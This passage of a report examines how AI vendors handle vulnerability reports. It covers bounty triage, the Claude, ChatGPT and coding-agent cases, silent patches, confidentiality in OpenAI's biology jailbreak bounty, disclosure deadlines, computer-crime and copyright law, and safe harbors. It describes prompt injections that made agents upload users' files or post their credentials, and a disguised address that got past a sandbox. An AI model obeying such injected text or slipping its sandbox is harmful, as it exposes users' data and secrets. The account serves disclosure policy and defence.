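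Four suppliers are too few to tell these explanations apart, and their systems predate today's chatbots. Still, the case gives a reason to doubt that a method of contact suited to software flaws will work equally well for flaws in a model.

### Two reports to Anthropic

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as Embrace The Red, devoted August 2025 to a "Month of AI Bugs", mostly in coding assistants. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts about products from about a dozen companies. The titles sort the vendors' responses only roughly:

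- Two titles include a CVE, for Anthropic's Claude Code and for GitHub Copilot.
- Two more describe flaws in the coding assistant Amp as fixed.
- The remaining 25 mention neither, including every title about Google's Jules, Amazon's Q Developer, Devin and Windsurf.

A vendor may have fixed a flaw even if the title doesn't mention the fix, so readers can't use the list to rank companies. The list shows that one determined researcher could quickly find similar weaknesses in much of an industry.

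Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes one of these reports. Claude Code, an assistant that writes and runs code, could use certain network commands without asking the user, so hidden instructions could make it leak data through them. Rehberger reported this on May 26, 2025, and proposed requiring user approval for the commands. The ticket soon received a High severity rating of 7.1, and Anthropic reported a fix on June 6, 11 days after the report. Rehberger thanked both the security team and the Claude Code team. He published his account about two months after the fix, and in it he doesn't mention having any special access.

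Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes his next case, which began much worse. Claude had gained the ability to run code with limited internet access. By default, it could reach only a short list of approved addresses, but the list included Anthropic's own service for developers. Instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's private files to the attacker's account on that service. In his demonstration, the stolen file contained the user's most recent conversation.

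Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne on October 25. The ticket was closed an hour later as out of scope, on the grounds that this was a model safety issue. He disagreed, writing, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." By October 30 Anthropic had told him that data theft of this kind was in scope and that the ticket had been closed because of a "process hiccup".

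Anthropic's rules had apparently already covered the flaw, so the reversal corrected a triage mistake rather than extending the scope. If a triager misread the rules, clearer instructions or a quick appeal might have worked as well as personal contact.

Rehberger's two reports to Anthropic, made five months apart, both described hidden instructions that caused data theft, but they got opposite first answers. The second was closed within the hour, even though Anthropic already knew him. The reason may have been that the first flaw had an obvious product fix in the list of commands, while the second looked more like a model following bad instructions. Yet Rehberger proposed a product fix for the second flaw too, which was to let Claude's code contact only the logged-in user's account.

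The account gives no date for a fix. In January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor showed that essentially the same method worked in Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product (Willison, 2026, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*). TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* connects the Cowork flaw to Rehberger's report, which he had first filed 81 days earlier. Anthropic may have repaired the original product and missed the newer one, but either way the changed answer in October did not prevent a close variant from working in January.

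### A reopened report about ChatGPT

The only source for the next case is Adam Uzonyi, an independent researcher who runs a programming school. Uzonyi (2026), in *Cross-Tenant Context Isolation Failure in ChatGPT*, says that during normal use, ChatGPT gave him detailed information that seemed to come from another person's files, including health data. He reported it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd.

The first reviewer closed the report as not reproducible and asked for proof of impact. Uzonyi filed again, insisting that the data was real, and that report was marked a duplicate. He then submitted a third with "URGENT" in the title. The earlier report was then reopened with a message saying that a broader internal review had confirmed the underlying issue, which "occurred only in narrow conditions." It was given the top priority rating, P1, and Uzonyi received $2,000. OpenAI says it fixed the problem,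 but his chronology gives no dates for any of these steps, so the time to repair is unknown.

He writes in the abstract that OpenAI confirmed the data belonged to another user, but later writes that OpenAI did not confirm this, or that the output contained personal information at all. The reopening and the reward are good evidence that there was a real technical problem, but not that ChatGPT disclosed a particular patient's records.

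Uzonyi identifies a problem that other AI vendors will also face. People outside the company may be unable to tell a leak of real personal data from invented data, and repeating the prompt won't settle the question if the leak depended on rare conditions. Someone has to compare the output with the company's own records, which a platform's triager probably can't do.

It is less clear what prompted OpenAI's review. Uzonyi describes no contact with its staff outside Bugcrowd. His repeated reports may have attracted attention, or OpenAI may have found the problem through work already under way. The case supports sending certain reports to someone with access to internal records, but it offers little evidence on whether the researcher needs to know that person.

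### How vendors engage researchers now

Vendors have several ways to work more closely with outsiders, and most involve choosing whom to work with.

#### Programs by application or invitation

OpenAI runs occasional private bounties on particular kinds of harm. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) cites dangerous biology content in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 as examples. The biology program now accepts applications continuously, and OpenAI told applicants to its GPT-5.5 round that they need not reapply for GPT-5.6. Keeping the same group reduces administrative work and lets testers build on what they learned about an earlier model. OpenAI may also pay smaller awards for partial successes, such as attacks that defeat only some of the safeguards.

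GitHub's invitation-only program applies the same idea to conventional security, with higher bounties and closer access to engineers. Google's Tokyo event applied it in person over a short period. An event lets researchers ask questions while they are still testing, but its value for fixing flaws depends on whether engineers keep working on the reports after it ends.

Anthropic's policy page offers what it calls a direct submission form, but HackerOne hosts the form, and submissions go to its bounty program. The form may save researchers some steps without putting them in touch with anyone at Anthropic.

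#### Grants

A grant pays for research before anyone knows whether it will find a flaw. TechRadar's *OpenAI is upping its bug bounty rewards as security worries rise* reports that OpenAI had funded 28 projects through its cybersecurity grants since 2023, fewer than 3% of the more than a thousand applications it received. Grants can also pay for defensive research, so this figure doesn't show how many people reported flaws to OpenAI.

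#### OpenAI's November 2026 announcement

On November 2, 2026, OpenAI announced higher bounties and a joint security effort with an outside firm, Cathedral Systems. TechRadar's *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* describes researchers from the two organizations testing OpenAI's infrastructure together. Volný's Czech news report *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) states that they will also check whether proposed repairs work. The project was still in preparation, and OpenAI had published no results.

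The announcement followed an internal sprint in which more than 250 people at OpenAI used its models to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to the company's *The defender’s window is closing*. The Czech report says that a quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part, using the coding assistant Codex to investigate suspected flaws and prepare fixes. Many teams that handle vulnerability reports lack this capacity, but outsiders can draw on it only if OpenAI gives them a channel. Cathedral has such a channel, while independent researchers still use the bounty program.

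The bounty changes bring in a reward for staying with the program. Help Net Security reports a five-tier loyalty scheme, bonuses for good reports and temporary bonus pools for testing new features. In an example that Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* relays, an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT that exposes users' messages has a base reward of $100,000. OpenAI multiplies this by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is of high quality. The total for a researcher in the top loyalty tier is $171,925, which implies a loyalty multiplier of 1.15:

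$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925

Without the loyalty bonus, the same report would earn $149,500, so OpenAI's formula adds as much for a researcher's standing as for an excellent report. Uzonyi's $2,000 award predates the new terms, and the back payments cover only the 30 days before the announcement. His case may also have been less serious than the example, since OpenAI said it occurred only in narrow conditions.

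The loyalty tiers might build working relationships between researchers and vendors, but they could equally reward researchers for repeatedly submitting reports through the same queue without speaking to an engineer.

### Whether contact caused the changes

The cases provide less evidence about the effect of personal contact than they first seem to. They differ in whether the researcher had any contact beyond the ordinary reporting channel and whether the public knew about the flaw before the vendor changed its answer.

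| Case | Response | Contact beyond the first channel | Publicity before the response | Source of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan Source | 9 of 19 suppliers promised a patch | Shared discussion board; joint searches | Publication date set in advance | Researchers |
| Language systems | 1 of 4 suppliers had acted by the 2022 talk | None described | Little press interest | Researchers |
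| Claude Code | Fix in 11 days | None described | None described | Researcher |
| Claude file uploads | Back in scope within 5 days | Anthropic contacted the researcher | Researcher had published | Researcher and press |
| ChatGPT data | Reopened and fixed; dates not given | None described | None described | Researcher |

After Rehberger published the Claude upload flaw, Anthropic told him it was in scope, SecurityWeek reports. The case looks like the best example of contact changing a decision, but the public record doesn't show whether Anthropic noticed the mistake because of his post, his complaint, or an internal review. In the Claude Code case, a fix came quickly without publicity or any reported special contact, which suggests that an ordinary channel can be enough when the triager recognizes the flaw.

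Trojan Source had a publication date from the start, so every supplier knew that customers would eventually learn about the flaw. The deadline may have motivated suppliers more than the discussion board did. Boucher and Anderson suggest that low press interest contributed to the weak response on language systems, which also implies that publicity matters, but they did not test this explanation.

#### Who gets an answer

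Researchers with contacts at a vendor tend to have a record of good findings, which is often how they got the contacts. Suppose 60% of their reports are valid, compared with 20% of everyone else's, and the vendor fixes 80% of valid reports no matter who sent them. The vendor would then fix 48% of the connected researchers' reports and 16% of the others', so contact would seem to triple the chance of a fix even though it had no effect.

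A company that ignores a well-known researcher such as Rehberger can expect a detailed blog post about it, while a student with the same finding may have no audience. If the company answers both but answers Rehberger faster, the difference may be due entirely to his readership rather than to his friendly relationship with its staff.

The quick closure of his upload report suggests that reputation helps less at the first review than one might expect. This may be because platform triagers work through a checklist and don't look up who sent each report. Reputation may matter more once someone wants the decision changed.

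#### Which cases become public

Public bounty reports are no better as a sample. *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026), a study of flaws that let users reach other people's data, draws on reports that HackerOne's customers chose to publish. All of them describe confirmed vulnerabilities, so a valid report that was wrongly rejected would not be among them. According to the study, the collection also overrepresents companies with mature security programs, especially makers of developer tools, and includes too few from finance and health care.

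Blogs probably have the opposite bias. A researcher has more reason to write about a company that closed a serious report within an hour than about one that replied politely and fixed the flaw. Researchers who tried a personal contact without success may also stay silent to protect the relationship, and those who gave up after the first rejection leave no account of what might have reversed it.

Collecting only cases in which the vendor changed its mind makes it harder to tell whether direct contact caused the change. Some intervention will have happened shortly before each change, and it is easy to credit the most memorable one. A fair sample would also include researchers who wrote to an engineer after a rejection and were rejected again.

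#### What a better test would look like

A vendor could learn much more about the effect of direct contact by randomly splitting comparable reports into two equal groups after triage confirms the flaws. Researchers in one group would continue through the normal queue, while those in the other would talk to the engineer responsible. The vendor would then compare how long the repairs took and whether variants of each attack still worked.

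Such a trial would need about 150 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 60% to 75% in the share fixed within 90 days. Google's AI bounty led to roughly 23 product changes in its first year, so even a large vendor might need to combine several years or programs. HackerOne or Bugcrowd could run the trial across many customers, but each would be studying an alternative to part of the service it sells.

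This design would not test whether direct contact gets wrongly rejected reports accepted, which seems to be what mattered in the ChatGPT case. To test that, the vendor would have to have its own staff review a random sample of rejected reports a second time. The share of rejections overturned would show how often the first review fails, which might be more useful to know.

### What closer engagement costs

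#### Favoritism

Any program that chooses its researchers will sometimes choose badly. The advantage for established researchers is unusually easy to measure in OpenAI's loyalty scheme, where the top tier adds $22,425 to the reward in the company's own example. The formula pays separately for report quality, so the loyalty bonus gives an established researcher more than a newcomer for an equally good report. Defenders could reasonably say that experienced researchers write reports that are easier to verify, but the quality payment already rewards that.

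Relationships between researchers and vendors are harder to inspect. A researcher who knows the right engineer may get a rejected report reopened by sending a message, while a stranger has to file again and risk having the new report marked as a duplicate, as Uzonyi did. If vendors respond to such messages, they have an appeals process that most people don't know about.

#### Dependence on the vendor

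A researcher who receives invitations, grants or loyalty-tier status from a vendor could lose them by annoying it. OpenAI, for example, decides who enters its biology program and how much it pays for a partial success. A tester who expects to apply again might describe a weak safeguard more gently than someone who doesn't. None of the cases shows that this happened, and many researchers would care more about their reputation among other researchers. But the incentive to soften criticism grows as the vendor provides more of a researcher's income.

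Cathedral's chief executive, Gavin Kliger, praised OpenAI's partnership as an important example for the industry before any results were available. That is normal for a supplier, but it makes such a firm a poor substitute for researchers with no commercial ties to OpenAI.

#### Staff time

Running a bounty through a platform still leaves a company's own staff with coordination work. *The platformization of cybersecurity*, based on interviews with 13 managers of bounty programs, describes how staff have to attract good hackers, deal with the volume of reports, find whoever inside the company is responsible for a flaw, and negotiate disclosure. Direct contact could shorten the search for the responsible person, but the process is then limited by how much time that person has.

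If a program receives 100 reports a week and an engineer spends two hours with each researcher, the conversations take 200 hours a week, or the full time of five engineers. Talking only to researchers whose flaws have been confirmed would reduce that to 50 hours if a quarter of the reports are valid, as HackerOne says of its customers' submissions. But then nobody would talk to the researchers whose valid reports were wrongly rejected during triage.

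Individual attention takes effort from researchers as well. Boucher and Anderson had to deal with outsourced platforms, company web forms and two kinds of email before CERT/CC gave them a shared place to talk. A researcher who has to cultivate a contact at every company will probably warn fewer of them about a flaw that affects them all.

Uzonyi proposes a narrower use of staff time, in which someone with access to internal records would review reports that claim to contain another person's data before anyone could close them as not reproducible. This would be practical for a vendor if such claims are uncommon, but people would soon learn to make the claim whenever they wanted a better reviewer. Asking first for the original conversation and its time stamp would let the reviewer dismiss many invented leaks without a long exchange.

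## Publication, confidentiality and legal risk for researchers

Even after a vendor accepts a report, the researcher's freedom to discuss it publicly depends on the program's rules, and sometimes on a contract the researcher signed before finding anything.

A researcher who takes a bounty usually gives up some control over the timing of disclosure. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Anthropic disclosure terms that bar researchers from revealing a vulnerability, or even its existence, without notifying the company. Anthropic adds that it supports their right to publish and asks "only to coordinate on the timing." OpenAI's biology bounty, however, removes the right to publish. Researchers can also end up without a public record, as Aonan Guan did when he reported flaws in three vendors' coding agents.

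### Three hijacked coding agents

GitHub lets software projects run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a code change or opens an issue (a bug report or a request). Some projects give these jobs to AI agents. An agent needs credentials, such as the project's key for the AI service and a token that lets it write to the repository. It also has to read text written by strangers.

Guan, a security engineer, found that he could hide instructions in text that an AI agent reads and make the agent reveal its credentials. With help from two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, he confirmed the attack on Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic's agent followed instructions in the title of a proposed change and posted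 the credentials as if they were a security finding. Google's agent published its own key in a public comment. Guan also bypassed the three extra layers of protection GitHub had given Copilot, although someone at the project first had to assign the malicious issue to Copilot.

Not every project that used these agents was at risk. By default, GitHub withholds a project's secrets when an outsider proposes a change from their own copy of the code. Some projects override this default, as Guan notes in his account in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026).

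Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic through HackerOne in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. It could, so the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and in November it paid $100. Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection." The company blocked the one command he had used and added security advice to the documentation. Guan argues that other commands can achieve the same result, and that Anthropic should have allowed only the few tools a code reviewer needs. He did not attempt a full bypass of the fix.

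Google paid $1,337 and added protective wording to its model's standing instructions. Guan points out that the agent still has the same tools, so an attacker who gets past the new wording could do the same damage.

GitHub first closed the report as "a known issue" that its staff could not reproduce. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's code and showed that GitHub had built a filter to keep credentials away from the commands the agent runs, which made it hard to call the leak intended behavior. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It described the flaw as a "previously identified architectural limitation", said it was exploring ways to restrict the exposure, and thanked Guan for prompting "some great internal discussions."

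The three rewards totaled $1,937, and Guan was still able to publish on April 15, 2026. The Next Web reports that none of the three vendors had issued an advisory or assigned a CVE.

There is a case for leaving such flaws out of the CVE catalog. An entry normally lists the affected versions and a corrected one, and GitHub had no corrected version to list. An entry might also mislead users into thinking an update would fix the problem. This argument is weaker for Anthropic, because it shipped a change that makes newer versions of its tool less exposed than older ones. Even without a fix, a notice would have been useful, because project owners could have taken away the agent's keys or stopped it from reading strangers' contributions.

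Anthropic's practice has also varied. Two flaws that the security firm Check Point found in Claude Code's handling of project settings have CVEs, according to ITPro's *Claude Code flaws left AI tool wide open to hackers*, but those were closer to conventional bugs. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists a CVE for a later prompt injection in Claude Code, which researchers triggered with a single malicious GitHub issue, much as Guan had done with Copilot. EchoLeak, another prompt injection, had received a CVE in 2025, so vendors can evidently assign them to prompt injections when they choose to.

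### Who a silent fix leaves uninformed

Guan had a second dispute with Anthropic in the same month. Claude Code's network sandbox is supposed to let the agent connect only to addresses the user has approved. Guan found a way to disguise a forbidden address as an approved one. He reported it on April 3, 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate.

Anthropic told SecurityWeek, in *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, that its staff had already found the flaw, put the fix in a public code repository on March 27 and shipped it in version 2.1.88 on March 31. If so, it was fair to mark Guan's report as a duplicate. Whether to tell users was a separate decision, and Anthropic neither assigned a CVE nor mentioned the flaw in its release notes.

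By Anthropic's dates, the flaw had been in the product for 162 days, since the sandbox became generally available on October 20, 2025. Guan says it lasted until version 2.1.90. An advisory would normally state the first safe version, so users would not have to choose between the two accounts.

A silent fix most obviously fails to reach users who stay on an old version. Many companies deliberately stay on one so that an update can't break their systems. They rely on scanners that compare their software with lists of known flaws, and these scanners can't detect a flaw that isn't listed.

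People who have already updated may also need to know about a flaw. Updating doesn't revoke a key that an attacker has already stolen, and the owner won't replace the key without a reason to suspect theft. Until November 26, 2025, for example, an earlier flaw in the same sandbox allowed all outside connections if a user chose the setting meant to block them. That flaw did receive a CVE, but the entry named a component library, not Claude Code. Guan complained that teams using the setting "had no way to know the sandbox was effectively off", and that nobody told them afterward.

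Organizations that pass on security warnings also have less information to share. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*, an alert from Thailand's computer emergency team, gives the researcher's and Anthropic's accounts of the second sandbox flaw and advises users to update. The alert has no CVE number that readers could use to check their own systems. Smaller AI companies building similar sandboxes lose a chance to learn from Anthropic's mistake.

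Other makers of coding agents also patch flaws quietly. In October 2026, the firm Pillar Security warned that OpenCode had quietly patched a critical flaw that let attackers run code on users' machines (Poireault, 2026, *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw*).

Vendors can reasonably delay an advisory for a short time, because attackers can use it to find the flaw and a week is long enough for automatic updates to reach most users. These reasons don't justify permanent silence, and they are weak when the code is public. Anthropic's repair to the sandbox was visible in the repository four days before it shipped, so attackers watching for security repairs could have studied it before the update was available. Customers who read only the release notes would not have learned about the repair at all.

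### Confidentiality in the biology bounties

OpenAI's biology bounty has much stricter terms. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked participants for one universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer five preset questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. Under the terms, "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI (2025) used the same sentence in its terms for an earlier round with ten questions.

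Keeping the prompts and completions secret is easy to defend, since they could help someone make a weapon. The preset questions probably need protection too, because if they leaked, people could prepare for them and OpenAI would have more trouble comparing one round with the next.

"Findings" is a broader term and could cover facts that wouldn't help an attacker, such as how many days a tester needed or whether an old jailbreak still worked after an update. Outsiders therefore depend on OpenAI to learn whether anyone has won the reward.

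The ban on sharing communications is the hardest part to justify on safety grounds. Guan could publish GitHub's first refusal next to its later payment, so readers could judge GitHub's conduct. A biology tester who thinks OpenAI has underrated a jailbreak or left it open can't show anyone the exchange, even with every dangerous detail removed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe an incentive to underrate jailbreaks. If OpenAI gave in to it, the tester would have no public way to dispute the rating.

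A tester who has promised to keep all findings secret also can't safely warn a competitor whose model has the same weakness. OpenAI could pass on the warning, but the published terms don't require it to.

The reward is also uncertain. OpenAI promises the full amount only to the first person who clears all the questions. Someone who finds a different jailbreak a day later may receive nothing and still has to keep it confidential.

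Applying is voluntary, and testers know the terms before they begin. Many would agree that methods for getting weapon instructions shouldn't be on the internet. But the confidentiality agreement doesn't bind someone who finds the same jailbreak independently. Academics who need publications also have little reason to join, so the program may lose some careful researchers who would have accepted a narrower restriction.

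### When publication helps users

In 2004, the legal scholar Peter Swire proposed a model for deciding when disclosure improves security, based on comparing how much attackers and defenders learn from publication. Secrecy protects a system less when attackers can probe it repeatedly, learn from each failure and easily tell one another what worked.

Chatbots mostly fit the second description, because anyone with an account can try thousands of prompts. This weakens the case for keeping jailbreaks secret, since other people may find them anyway. But Swire's comparison also depends on what defenders can do with the information, which varies greatly among AI flaws.

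| Flaw | What users can do once they know | What attackers gain from full details |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked coding agents | Remove the agent's access to secrets; replace exposed keys | A method they can adapt to other agents |
| Sandbox bypass | Update; check past connections | A way into old versions |
| EchoLeak, after Microsoft's repair | Look for signs of past theft | Ideas for attacks on similar assistants |
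| Universal biology jailbreak | Almost nothing | Possibly help with a weapon |

The case for telling users is strong in the first two rows, where users control the settings or the version and some can protect themselves only if they know about the flaw. With the biology jailbreak, the possible victims have nothing to update and only the vendor can repair the safeguard, so publishing the method mainly helps people who want to misuse it.

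A researcher can also publish some of the information and withhold the rest. For example, a researcher could report that a coding agent leaks keys when it reads strangers' comments, but withhold the working attack text. Project owners would know what to change, and attackers would learn something, but less than from a full demonstration. Even for a biology jailbreak, knowing that one exists could matter to a government deciding how far to trust a vendor's safeguards.

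### Why fixed deadlines fit AI flaws poorly

A researcher who sets a fixed deadline tells the vendor at the start when the details will become public, often 90 days later. At the deadline, the researcher publishes whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, though they may allow a short extension if a repair is nearly ready. Without a deadline, the vendor loses little by delaying, because its customers bear the risk and don't know about it. A deadline works only if the researcher is free to publish, so a tester who has signed OpenAI's agreement can't set one.

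#### No complete fix

When a 90-day disclosure deadline arrives, it is usually clear whether the vendor has fixed a conventional bug, but it was less clear for the flaws Guan found. By the time he published, Anthropic had blocked one command and Google had reworded its instructions, so both could say they had acted. Guan could reasonably answer that the underlying weakness remained.

A researcher who finds a flaw that may never be completely fixed has no good date to publish. Publishing gives attackers a method that may need only small changes to work, while waiting could leave users without a warning indefinitely. A deadline limits that wait, but it doesn't establish when users will be safe.

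#### Several vendors

Coding agents can install plugins, and cautious users pin each one to a reviewed version. In May 2026, the security firm AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all failed to check that they had received the pinned version. An attacker could therefore replace a trusted plugin with malicious code, in some cases through an automatic update. AIR told the four vendors in June.

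According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI had released patches by September 18, but Microsoft had not. Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without patching it and was advising users to move to a newer product.

If AIR had waited for all four vendors, it would never have published, because Google had no patch planned. If it had published when the first patch came out, users of the other three products would have had no fix. The patch itself could have revealed the flaw, since anyone who compared the old and new versions of one agent could look for the same mistake in the others. Publishing on a separate date for each product, as Rehberger did in his Month of AI Bugs, doesn't solve this when the first post exposes a weakness that the other products share.

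AIR went public about three months after telling the vendors, while Copilot was still unpatched. Publishing then seems defensible because users could act on the information. Gemini CLI users could switch products. Copilot users could check where their plugins were stored, because the attack on Copilot depends on a naming trick that GitHub already blocks but Bitbucket and some other hosts allow. AIR also had a commercial reason to publish, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says were not affected.

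#### Discovery by other people

Ninety days may also be too long to keep a flaw secret now that AI tools find bugs quickly. If, for illustration, there were a 1% chance each day that someone else would discover the same flaw, the chance of this happening within 90 days would be 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%. At 0.1% a day, it would be about 9%. The right length for an embargo therefore depends heavily on how easily others can find the same flaw, which nobody involved is likely to know.

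Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, with a maximum embargo of 90 days. In a mailing-list post, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), he sets out the choice between handling reports privately and publishing them immediately. He writes that there are now so many reports that managing them privately leads to more accidental leaks, and that developers also paste secret reports into public AI services to get help with repairs. If the projects published reports immediately, he says, many more volunteers could work on them.

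Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons to keep the embargoes. They said that some AI companies promise business customers not to train models on their private prompts, and that new data takes about six months to reach a public model, which is longer than the embargo. They also said that AI searches are still slow and expensive, so it is an exaggeration to say anyone could repeat a discovery. Stanley doubted the first two points. He decided for now to keep reminding colleagues to use embargoes only when necessary, and to be careful with AI services when they do.

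In a paper abstract that Schneier (2026) shares in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, Melissa Hathaway argues that AI now finds flaws so quickly that governments, vendors and infrastructure operators must coordinate disclosure and speed up repairs. She treats repair as the bottleneck, which a shorter deadline wouldn't remove.

### Legal exposure

Researchers can avoid a bounty's confidentiality terms by refusing the money, but they are still bound by the law and by the terms of service they accepted when they opened an account.

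#### Terms of service and account bans

A vendor can close a researcher's account without going to court. AI companies' terms commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or reverse-engineer the product, and security researchers often need to do both. GitHub reopened Guan's report on Copilot after he presented evidence from reverse engineering. He doesn't mention any objection from GitHub, but a more cautious researcher might not have gathered that evidence.

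An account ban does more harm in AI research than in much conventional security work. Someone who studies a downloaded program can usually keep working on their own copy after a ban. Most leading chatbots run only on the vendor's servers, so a banned researcher can't continue testing or check whether a fix works.

#### Computer-crime law

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. Companies can also sue under it for some losses. Logging in with a stolen password clearly breaks this law, but it is much less clear whether a paying customer breaks it by typing a strange request into a chatbot.

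In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in Van Buren v. United States, the case of a police officer who had looked up a license plate for money. The Court held that people entitled to obtain information don't exceed authorized access just because they have an improper purpose. The ruling should help researchers who test only their own accounts, but it doesn't settle whether getting past a model's safeguard could count as unauthorized access.

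In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." A prompt injection that steals email looks like a security flaw, so a researcher who tests for one has a good claim to protection. Someone who tests whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice or treats job applicants unfairly has a weaker claim, because those are not security failures. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, but had not received that guidance by the start of 2026.

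The policy also has limits that apply to all researchers. It guides only federal prosecutors, so a state can still bring charges under its own law and a company can still sue. A later administration could withdraw it.

#### Copyright law

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice. Good-faith security research already has an exemption. Researchers asked for another that would let them test generative AI models for problems such as bias without fear of liability under Section 1201.

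The Copyright Office advised against the proposed exemption from section 1201 in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed the advice. The Office accepted that such research was important but concluded that an exemption would not remove the obstacles researchers described, such as account bans, because these came from the companies that control the platforms, not from section 1201. It suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

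This reasoning is partly reassuring because it casts doubt on whether ordinary prompting violates section 1201 at all. But it isn't a ruling that jailbreaking is legal, and a court could see a particular technique differently. Researchers who study bias also did not get the explicit protection that security researchers have.

### What a safe harbor can promise

Because the law is unclear, researchers depend largely on promises from the companies they test. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that HackerOne introduced a standard promise for AI research, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, on January 20, 2026. HackerOne's customers can adopt it and display a banner on their program page.

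A company that adopts HackerOne's safe harbor for AI testing agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized and not to take legal action over it, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*. The company also grants limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service and supports researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. The authorization is probably the most valuable part, because anti-hacking law punishes unauthorized access and a prosecutor would have trouble building a case around tests that the owner had approved in advance.

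The safe harbor covers only AI systems that the company owns or controls. Many AI products combine several companies' systems, so one company's permission may not be enough. Anthropic's code-review agent, for example, ran on GitHub's service when Guan attacked it. If Anthropic had adopted the safe harbor, it could have authorized tests of the agent but not of GitHub's service. Similarly, a shop whose chatbot is built on another company's model can allow jailbreak tests, but the model's developer can still block the account that sends the prompts.

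A company also can't stop prosecutors from bringing charges, or customers from suing if a test accidentally exposes their data. It can, however, tell a court that it approved the research.

#### How many policies include one

Piao and colleagues' survey of AI vendors shows how common safe harbors of any kind are. Of the policies that mention AI, 67% have a safe harbor clause, compared with 18% of the rest. Piao and colleagues made the same comparison for other parts of the policies:

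| Part of the policy | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbor | 67% | 18% |
| Expected response times | 65% | 31% |
| Prohibited actions | 60% | 51% |
| Rules on publication | 56% | 50% |
| Legal compliance | 46% | 36% |

The 67% covers only 48 vendors, or about 32 with a safe harbor. Adding the 18% of the other 120 brings the total to about 54, roughly one in five of the 264 vendors surveyed. Vendors that mention AI probably offer legal protection more often because companies with more developed policies tend to include more provisions of every kind.

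A safe harbor in a policy that mentions AI doesn't necessarily cover tests of a model's behavior, because it may have come from an older policy written for websites and apps. One policy in the survey prohibits "any actions that could potentially harm our LLM systems", and a researcher could reasonably wonder whether a jailbreak counts as harm. The legal sections are often just as vague. Of the policies that have compliance requirements but don't mention AI, three-quarters name no specific law.

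About 44% of the policies that mention AI have no section on publication, so researchers reading them can't tell whether they would lose a reward or legal protection for writing about a flaw.

A vendor can also define good faith so narrowly that useful research falls outside it. In Anthropic's terms, as CyberScoop quotes them, good-faith researchers test "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and do only what is "minimally required" to prove that it exists. The second condition protects customers from a tester who copies a whole database when one record would prove the flaw. It works less well for flaws that appear only intermittently. A researcher who runs the same injection fifty times to estimate its success rate is gathering evidence that a triager needs, but every run after the first success arguably exceeds the minimum.

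## What a better disclosure framework for AI would contain

A vendor can let researchers repeat an attack fifty times by changing a sentence in its policy. Warning every company that has the same flaw is harder, because competitors have to agree on what a report should contain, who receives it and when to tell the public. Several groups have proposed ways to do this, and researchers have tried some of them at a hacker conference.

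### Proposals and trials

#### Standard reports and broad programs

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), the 34-author paper that Longpre and Appel summarize, offers a standard report form, legal wording that vendors can adopt to protect researchers, and designs for bounties that cover both safety and security flaws. On the form, a researcher identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, names the policy it violates, and adds tags that help the recipient prioritize reports.

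Under the proposed safe harbor, the vendor would promise to take no legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher broke its testing rules. Researchers could also stay anonymous while talking with the vendor as it reproduced and fixed the flaw. Many companies offer only an email address, which makes this difficult. Longpre and Appel argue mainly from practice in software security and don't test whether these changes would get more AI flaws fixed.

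#### A trial at DEF CON

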